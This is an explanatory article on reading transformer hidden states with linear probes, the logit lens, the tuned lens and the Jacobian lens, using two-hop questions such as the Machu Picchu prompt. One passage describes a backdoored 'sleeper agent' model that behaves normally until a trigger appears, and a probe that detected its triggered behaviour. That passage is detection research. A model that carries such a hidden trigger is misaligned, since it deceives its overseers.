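# Linear probes, the logit lens and the intermediate steps they find or miss in transformers

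## What is an intermediate entity, and how can behaviour show that a model computed one?

Linear probes and the logit lens are methods for reading the internal states of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. These states are long lists of unlabelled numbers that the transformer computes between taking in a text and predicting the next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to guess from those numbers what the model is representing. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own last step, which turns numbers into words, to numbers from earlier in the computation. Researchers use both methods to look for steps that a model computes on the way to an answer but does not write out.

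Much of this work uses questions that need two facts in sequence. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a person works out who Bob's mother is and then whom she works for. Her name appears in neither the question nor the answer. A language model that names the boss straight away may have taken the same two steps internally, in which case the network should contain some trace of the mother, or it may have reached the boss by another route. Probes and lenses sometimes find this trace. In other cases they find nothing, although the model's answers are hard to explain without the missing step. This raises the question of how well reading the internal states can prove that a model did or did not take a step.

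### One question's path through a transformer

Questions of this kind are called two-hop questions. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives one as a sentence to complete: "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is". The correct continuation is "Spanish".

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and for each one the model looks up a starting vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 2 7B, one of the models in that study). Every layer does two jobs at every position. Its attention part brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, transforms what has gathered at the position. Much of a model's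 stored factual knowledge seems to sit in the MLPs. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

h(ℓ+1, i) = h(ℓ, i) + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state h(ℓ, i) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Layers only add to this vector, so researchers think of it as a running sum at each position, which they call the residual stream. A hidden state is therefore also a residual-stream activation.

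After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Spanish" has the highest probability.

Peru appears nowhere in the prompt. If the model works it out, the earliest plausible place is the last token of "Picchu", because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the name is incomplete before that token. At that token, a middle layer might retrieve the fact that Machu Picchu is in Peru. Attention could then carry the result to the final "is", where a later layer could retrieve the language of Peru. The model runs through its layers once, from bottom to top, so it must find the country at a lower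 layer than the one that holds the country's language. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the order would be right about half the time.

### Composing two facts or remembering the answer

A two-hop question chains two facts, usually written (s, r1, b) and (b, r2, o). For example, if the subject s is Machu Picchu, the relation r1 can link it to its country b, and the relation r2 then links that country to the answer o. The question doesn't name b, which is called the bridge entity or intermediate entity. The arithmetic counterpart is an intermediate value, such as the 21 in (4 + 17) * 2. In latent composition, the model combines the two steps internally without writing b down.

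A right answer does not establish that the model computed the intermediate entity. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" without identifying France, because so many texts mention the tower and Paris together. The crudest shortcut is memorising the whole question. A model may also have learned that certain phrasings tend to end in certain answers, in which case the subject of the question has little effect on the answer.

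Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to count how often models use shortcuts and how often they reason latently. To catch shortcuts, they rephrased each question or masked part of it, such as the subject or one of the relations, and checked whether the model still produced the answer. They counted a question as latent reasoning only if it passed this filter, had a single answer, and the model went through the right bridge entity when it reasoned in writing. For Llama 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions showed a shortcut and only 328 met the standard for latent reasoning. Across the eight models in the study, about 6% to 10% of questions met that standard. The written-reasoning requirement is weak evidence, since a model that writes "Peru" when asked to reason step by step need not represent Peru when it answers at once. But the counts show that few questions in an ordinary collection are safe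 to use as tests of latent reasoning.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise countries, runs it on the hidden states for the Machu Picchu prompt, and finds no sign of Peru. The model may have stored a direct link from Machu Picchu to Spanish and never represented Peru, in which case the probe is right. Or the model may have represented Peru at a position the researcher did not check, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The probe's score would be the same in either case, so showing that the probe missed a real computation requires separate evidence that the computation took place.

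If a model's training data contains each fact but never the combination, the model cannot guess its way to the answer, and it still answers correctly more often than chance, then it has combined the facts somehow. The first two conditions are hard to verify when the training data runs to trillions of words.

### Throwing out the questions with shortcuts

One approach is to use real-world facts but discard every question that a model might answer by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test set this way, called SOCRATES, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without computing the year, because Johansson's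 name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and because the United States is a reasonable guess for a host country.

The team therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose relations and facts to remove cases that a model could guess from the frequency of an answer or from a partial match between names. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right among those for which it gets both single facts right, so missing facts don't lower the score.

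The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when it was a country but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. Models did far better overall when they wrote out their reasoning.

The filter relies on an estimate of what the models had read, and most developers do not publish their training data, so some shortcuts will have slipped through. They are unlikely to account for a rate of 80%, though, because the filter was designed to remove them. The 5% rate is just as important for work with probes. If models almost never answer such questions, a probe's failure to find a year in their hidden states would be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence about how well the probe works.

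### Teaching a model facts that nobody had written down

Balesni and colleagues instead invented the facts. No document on the internet contains their claims about a couple called Russ and Hay or a city called Showing, so a model can learn them only from the training data the experimenters supplied.

They made up 693 triplets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, and fine-tuned four models on them: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. To teach the models to combine two facts, the training data for 450 of the triplets included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the single facts and tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

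All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when allowed to reason in writing, but they scored at chance without doing so. For the two open models, the experimenters could also measure the probability given to the right city, and it was no higher than for a city drawn at random from the test set.

Two attempts to help the model failed. In one, the experimenters trained Llama's lower layers on the first facts and a higher block of layers on the second, so that a single pass would reach the facts in the right order. In the other, they added a training signal that trained the hidden state at the end of the bridge entity's description to indicate that entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. They tentatively attribute this to the bridge entity's two roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an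 output, but the second fact needs Hay as an input, and the two forms may not match.

A later experiment in the same paper found that a transformer could sometimes combine facts it had learned separately. The experimenters kept the first fact fictional but took the second from the real world. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language, a fact the model already had from its original training. They trained the model only on the invented first facts, without paraphrases or example two-hop questions. In preliminary runs, they found that the paraphrases, the learning rate and the number of training passes did not explain the difference from the earlier result. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the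 real ones about 65% of the time. It answered the two-hop questions, without written reasoning, about 20% of the time.

That is a poor result, roughly a third of what the model's knowledge of the separate facts would have allowed, but it is still the cleanest evidence in the set. Nadia appears only in the fine-tuning data, which never connects her with Scala's creator, so the model must have used Scala in some way to score above chance.

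The models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of composition, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can learn a direct link between them.

It is unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related asymmetry in models that have both facts. They combine the facts reliably when the second hop is within the training distribution, but fail when it is outside. Models presumably used a real fact about Scala many times during their original training, but they have rarely used a newly taught fact about Hay. In any case, failures with invented facts don't show that models can't combine ordinary ones.

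### How far current models get without writing

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do much more multi-hop reasoning than the older models in those experiments. That month, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 newly written prompts and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens on all 540 runs of each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

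The most informative prompts form a series of increasing length. The shortest starts from Belgrade. The model has to find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description, then replace parts of that description with further descriptions.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
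|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study was informal, as its author says, and the hop labels on its charts may be off by one. Each percentage comes from repeating the same question, so the 540 runs cover only 24 questions. The 20% in the last row (four runs out of twenty) could be luck, because few surnames are very short or very long, which leaves only a handful of plausible elements. Accuracy falls steadily down the table, as one would expect if the model had to work out each added link, though longer wording might also lower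 it. Chain length cannot be the only factor, because on another question, about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of a grain, Astra scored 100% both on a short version and on one that first made it identify a country from its flag.

A separate test removes the need to recall facts about the world. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, Astra answered all 1,000 questions in a look-up task with chains of up to ten links. The older GPT-5.5 answered 63%. Astra can follow ten links of look-up but has difficulty with five or six links of recall, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in retrieving the facts.

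None of this comes automatically with size or data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, on about the easiest two-hop problem possible. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people shared a birth year with one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. Yet in experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but had far more training, had some success combining facts from a prompt.

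Astra's architecture may partly explain its lead. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the model uses recurrent depth, or looping, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports by saying that the company had limited its use. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. If the bridge entity emerges in a higher layer than the one that stores a fact about it, such a model can still retrieve the fact on the second pass. Subramani suspects that this is why Astra does so well. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops but credits its general performance mainly to better training.

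For testing probes, the cause matters less than the result. Subramani wrote many of the questions from scratch, so they are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data, and a single remembered association is unlikely to be enough to answer the longer ones. Subramani acknowledges that Astra might answer some of them without working out every intermediate step.

### What a right answer leaves open

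Behaviour of this kind can show that a model combined its facts, but not at which layer or position the bridge entity appeared, or whether one appeared at all. The account above, with the country in a middle layer and the language in a later one, is a hypothesis that the answers alone do not test. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether models resolve the hops in the order of the layers.

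The Scala experiment also leaves open how the model computes the answer. The model may retrieve Scala when it reads Nadia's name and then look up the creator. Or fine-tuning may have shifted the hidden state for "Nadia" until it resembled the one for Scala, so that a single look-up finds Martin Odersky. Both would produce the same 20%. We also can't tell from the answers whether a model uses one stored copy of a fact for both hops or keeps a separate copy for each. And a wrong answer doesn't prove that the bridge entity was missing, because the model may have found it and then failed at the second hop.

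To learn more, researchers combine behaviour with causal intervention. They change part of a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. If the state at "Picchu" contains something that stands for Peru, then replacing it with whatever stands for Brazil should change the answer from Spanish to Portuguese. Yang, Sun and colleagues used a blunter intervention, preventing the final position in Llama 2 from attending to the subject of the question. The probability of the model's answer fell by 40 to 50% at the most sensitive layers, and it fell about as much for the questions they had classed as shortcuts as for those they had classed as latent reasoning. So the answer depends on information from the subject's position, but that information could be "Peru" or already "Spanish".

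## How does a linear probe read a hidden state?

A researcher can test whether the state at "Picchu" contains Peru, Spanish or neither by training a linear probe on hidden states whose labels are already known. For each possible label, the probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the label with the highest score.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. Other researchers had trained similar classifiers on word vectors in 2015, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The method soon became a standard way of studying language models.

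### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether Llama 2 7B has computed a landmark's country by the end of the landmark's name. The researcher first chooses a layer and token position, for example the last token of the name after layer 15. Each other layer or position would need its own probe. The researcher then runs the model on prompts about several thousand landmarks and saves the hidden state there, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each saved state is labeled with the landmark's country, taken from an atlas so that the label is correct even when the model can't identify the country.

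The probe turns a hidden state h into a probability for each country y:

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table with one row of 4,096 weights per country, and b holds one extra number per country. Multiplying Peru's row by the hidden state and adding Peru's entry in b gives Peru's score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the model's own output. (The logit lens has the same form but uses the model's unembedding matrix instead of a trained W.)

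Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the training states. For one hidden state, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct country. It is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.61 when it is one in a hundred. Alain and Bengio point out that minimizing the average loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

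The last step is to test the probe on states that were not used to train it. In a typical modern recipe, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 64% of the labelled states for training, 16% for validation and 20% for the final test. It first rescales each dimension of the state to have the same average and spread, calculating the rescaling from the training states alone so that no information about the test set leaks in. It also adds an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and chooses the penalty's strength by accuracy on the validation set. Rescaling matters because the penalty treats all weights alike. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that without rescaling, dimensions with a large spread are penalized very little, even if they are useless.

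Which position to probe depends on the variable. To test whether a model represents which of two numbers is larger, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) probes the last token of the prompt, because the model has read both numbers by then. In the Machu Picchu prompt, a probe on the final "is", unlike one on "Picchu", would test whether information about the country has reached the position where the model produces its answer.

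When the variable is a number, such as the 21 in (4 + 17) * 2, researchers can replace the classifier with a linear regression. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann did this in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) for small networks trained on functions whose intermediate values they knew. They tried to predict each value from each hidden layer and scored the result by R², the share of the value's variance that the regression explains. Always guessing the average value gives an R² of zero.

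### How good is good?

Belinkov gives the example of a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. It is hard to tell whether that is high or low without a worse method's score to compare it with.

The weakest baseline is a guess that ignores the hidden state. With K equally common labels, such a guess is right one time in K and has a cross-entropy loss of ln K. That loss is 0.69 for two labels, 3.91 for fifty and 6.91 for a thousand, so losses from tasks with different numbers of labels are not comparable. If some labels are more common than others, the uninformed guess improves. For example, if 30% of the landmarks are in France, always answering "France" is right 30% of the time, so a probe with 35% accuracy is only slightly better, even if there are fifty countries. A probe can also get a loss below ln K without using the hidden state, by setting W to zero and using b to match how common each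 country is.

For yes-or-no variables, many researchers report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes.

A stricter test compares the probe's score with that of a probe on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random first layers still cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers mix the input in ways that can make it easier to classify, so a good score on a trained model may not reflect anything the model learned.

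Testing a probe on landmarks from its training set can also inflate its score. If a researcher writes ten prompts about each landmark and splits the prompts at random, Machu Picchu will probably appear in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn to recognise the name "Machu Picchu" in the hidden state and associate it with Peru, even if the model never retrieved the country. Keeping all prompts about a landmark in the same set prevents this.

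That remedy doesn't work when the labels are themselves the entities. A probe that picks out one person among a thousand has a separate row of weights for each person, and it can't learn a useful row for someone who never appears as a label in training. The same people must then appear as answers in both the training and test sets, but the questions leading to them can differ. If Ann is both Bob's mother and Carol's boss, the researcher can train on the question about Bob's mother and test on the one about Carol's boss.

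### Ten examples per entity

There are only about 200 countries, but other kinds of bridge entity are far more numerous. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) used linear probes to look for the unnamed person, Bob's mother, in questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The small transformers it studied had learned facts about populations of 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people.

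A probe that picks out one of 1,000 people from hidden states of 4,096 numbers needs a row of 4,096 weights for each person, about 4.1 million in all. A training set of 10,000 labelled states contains only ten states per person, and the probe has about 410 weights for every state, so it could fit the set perfectly even if someone had shuffled the labels. For each person, it only has to find a weighted sum that is high for ten states and low for the other 9,990. In 4,096 dimensions such a sum almost always exists, whether or not it has anything to do with the person.

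Once the probe fits every training label, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. Doubling all the weights moves each probability closer to one or zero. Gao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow towards infinity. The probe is just as confident on new states, but its predictions for them are often wrong.

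A probe can be far more accurate than chance and still have a higher loss than a uniform guess. For example, an overfitted probe might give the right person a probability of 0.9 on 30% of the test states and one in a million on the rest. Its accuracy is 30%, or 300 times chance, but its average loss is 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 13.8, about 9.7, compared with 6.9 for a uniform guess. A loss above the baseline can therefore come from overconfidence, even when the hidden states contain plenty of information about the person.

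The L2 penalty limits this, and its strength can change the result considerably. Using hateful-speech labels and Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues' probes averaged 67.6% accuracy across layers with a fixed penalty and 75.0% with a tuned one. On an easier set of statements about cities, both probes exceeded 99% at their best layer. Another remedy is to compress the hidden states before fitting the probe. *Grounding Probes* keeps only the k directions along which the states vary most, so a yes-or-no probe has k + 1 numbers to fit. However, the compression may discard the direction along which the variable of interest lies.

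A yes-or-no probe is less likely to overfit. On a 4,096-dimensional hidden state it has 4,097 parameters to fit, so 10,000 examples provide more than two per parameter. Larger projects can avoid overfitting too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, reports little or none, despite many passes through the training data. A low score from a probe that distinguishes a thousand people, with ten examples of each, is much weaker evidence of missing information than a low score from a yes-or-no probe trained on thousands of examples.

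### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

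| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the non-linear one memorises far better, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is also imperfect evidence, since it learned most of the random labels.

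Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read in the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise labels for words. Similarly, a landmark's name may be so easy to recognise in a low layer that the probe supplies the country from memory instead of reading it from the hidden state.

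*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same label there. The best way to solve the task is therefore pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The kind of probe it proposes scored 74.48% on them and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Both objections are reasonable. A hidden state that preserves each word's identity makes random labels easier to learn, so control accuracy depends partly on the model. Selectivity is best treated as a warning about memorisation, and the 26-point gap between 97.2 and 71.2 is not a measure of pure grammatical knowledge.

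Control tasks also help only when the test set repeats items from training. As Hewitt and Liang note, no probe can beat chance on the random label of a word it has never seen. If the researcher holds out whole landmarks, a probe would score at chance on a control task that assigns each landmark a random country. The control is then unnecessary, because the split already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing each landmark's country.

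Probes can exploit other regularities, which require other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where a state came from. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

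### How powerful should a probe be?

A linear probe will miss a variable that the model stores in a non-linear form. A more powerful probe might find it, but might also learn to compute the variable on its own. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a large probe on the state at "Picchu" could learn its own mapping from landmarks to countries. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes also need more data.

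Belinkov cites an opposing argument that the most complex probe is the right one, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state holds. This is correct for information in Shannon's sense, which doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. But by that measure, a network's later layers never contain more information about the input than the first, so probing them could never reveal progress. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of computer code. A person could recognize the danger in time to escape only from the picture, even though the code contains more information.

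Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced Shannon's measure with one that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of classifiers that the reader may use. The information about y that such a reader can get from h is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

The first term is the lowest average loss that any classifier in V can reach without seeing h, and the second is the lowest it can reach with h. If V contains every possible classifier, the difference is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, one can estimate the difference by subtracting a linear probe's test loss from the loss of the best guess made without h. Suppose a probe that distinguishes 1,000 equally common people has a test loss of 4.9. The best guess without h has a loss of 6.9, so the estimate is 6.9 − 4.9 = 2.0, which is equivalent to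 narrowing 1,000 candidates to about 135.

Whether information is usable depends on who is reading it. An intercepted message may completely determine the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can add information in Shannon's sense. Similarly, the letters of "Machu Picchu" determine the country from the start, and a transformer's layers may convert that information into a form a linear probe can read.

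Usable information can't be negative on average, because the reader can always ignore h. The overfitted probe with a loss of 9.7 would give an estimate of −2.8, so that estimate must be wrong. Xu and colleagues prove limits on such errors. The limits tighten with more examples but are looser for more complex sets of classifiers, so a powerful reader needs more data before its score is trustworthy.

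Linear probes are a good choice for transformers in particular. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention and the unembedding matrix also read hidden states through linear maps, so any feature that passes through them must have a linear form. To see what happens without that constraint, they trained a small transformer with a non-linear output stage to do modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. In those runs, the states contained the answer mostly in a form that a linear probe could not use.

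Researchers can also measure a probe's accuracy and complexity together instead of choosing how powerful the probe should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so a variable scores well only if a simple rule recovers it.

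### A probe made from two averages

The simplest probes involve no training by trial and error. To distinguish landmarks in Peru from those elsewhere, a researcher can average the hidden states for each group and subtract one average from the other:

u = mean(h for Peru) − mean(h for elsewhere)

The result is a direction, u, in the space of hidden states. To score a new state, the researcher multiplies it by u, number by number, and adds up the products. The researcher can set the threshold halfway between the scores of the two averages. With more than two groups, the researcher can assign each state to the group with the nearest average.

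Averaging is unlikely to fit coincidences in the labels, which makes this method attractive when examples are scarce. But it doesn't discount dimensions that vary widely for irrelevant reasons, whereas a trained probe can. When Gao and colleagues compared the two across six models and six datasets, this method was about four percentage points less accurate than their tuned probe at the best layer and seven points less accurate on average across layers. Its directions were more stable, on average across layers, when they repeated the calculation without a fifth of the data.

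This method sometimes works very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers made a direction from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Although these prompts did not contain the trigger, the direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. This result may be due more to the model than to the method, because the model's normal and triggered hidden states were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

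Saurez and colleagues use no labelled examples. They run the model on the names of the classes, such as "France" and "South Korea", and subtract the average of the resulting vectors from each one. They then use the resulting "France" vector as the direction for recognising France in phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They apply this method to the outputs of individual attention heads rather than to the full hidden state.

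### What a good score establishes

Suppose the original probe names the right country for 80% of landmarks that weren't in its training data, while always guessing the most common country would be right for 15%. The country is then decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from Llama 2 7B's hidden state after layer 15, at the last token of the name, for landmarks and prompts like those in the test set. Rare landmarks or differently worded prompts would need a new test, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the country to answer the question.

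## How do the logit lens and its successors read a hidden state without labels?

To train a probe that can find Peru in a hidden state, a researcher has to list the possible countries and collect thousands of labelled states. The logit lens avoids both steps by applying the model's unembedding matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary, to a hidden state from a middle layer. The newer tuned lens and Jacobian lens first correct for the layers that the state has not yet passed through.

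### Stopping the sum early

Because layers only add to the running sum, the final hidden state at position i is the state after layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add:

h(L, i) = h(ℓ, i) + u(ℓ+1, i) + … + u(L, i)

Here L is the last layer, and each u is what one layer adds. The model's output is softmax(W_U norm(h(L, i))), where norm is the final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix, written with one row per token. If every u is zero, the earlier state takes the place of the final one:

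logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens gives the prediction that the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to a blogger called nostalgebraist, who applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2020. GPT-2's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

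*J-Space* (2026) gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The derivation explains why "eight" should appear, since it is a sensible next word, but not why "spider" should, since the model is not about to write it. An entity the model isn't about to name shows up only if the direction that represents it in the middle of the network resembles the direction that makes the model output its name. The two are often similar, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

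The logit lens works best in late layers because few updates remain, so treating them as zero changes little. In earlier layers, it leaves out most of the computation. The direction that represents a concept may also change between layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix. If a model stores Peru along one direction after layer 10 and along another at the output, applying the logit lens at layer 10 will measure Peru along the wrong direction.

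Belrose and colleagues found signs of such changes in several models. The further apart two layers were, the less similar the statistical patterns of their hidden states. A few dimensions with very large variance could dominate this comparison. In the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers.

The lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues compared the average of its predictions over many texts with the average of the model's final predictions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The gap between the average final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, was only 0.0068 bits. A researcher who finds "Peru" high in a readout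 should therefore check that it isn't equally high for landmarks in other countries.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens adds two learned corrections to the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The vector b represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A converts the state into the coordinates of the final layer. Each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues trained them on ordinary text, using the model's final output at each position as the target instead of human labels and minimizing the KL divergence between the readout and that output.

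With these corrections, the readouts were less biased than the logit lens's and predicted text better at every depth, including in BLOOM. Corrections trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it.

However, this training target is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps, because it rewards the lens for replacing them with the model's final answer. Suppose the state at the final "is" of the Machu Picchu prompt contains Peru, and the model ends up giving "Spanish" a probability of 90%. If the lens shows "Peru" and gives "Spanish" only 1%, its loss on that state is at least 3.8. It could reduce the loss almost to zero by learning to predict "Spanish" when the state contains signs of both Peru and a question about a language.

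Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in the list.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely used the hidden state. Its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b, which is the same for every text. When the researchers removed b, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts.

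### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained correction with one calculated from derivatives. It measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's later states, and averages the effect over many texts.

The first step is to compute how the final state at position j would respond to a tiny change in the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ. Position j can be the same as i or later, since attention carries information forward. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the result is a 4,096 × 4,096 table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit change in one number of the earlier state.

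The second step is to average these tables:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i) over prompts, positions i, and positions j ≥ i

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used to train the model. The result is one matrix per layer, which they insert before the model's usual last step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

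The lens can show "Peru" instead of "Spanish" because it averages the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts. On the Machu Picchu prompt itself, strengthening Peru in a middle layer should make "Spanish" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix the concept with its use in that question. Few of the 1,000 prompts ask for a country's language, though, so the average instead keeps a more general effect of strengthening Peru, which is to make the model more likely to write "Peru" at some point.

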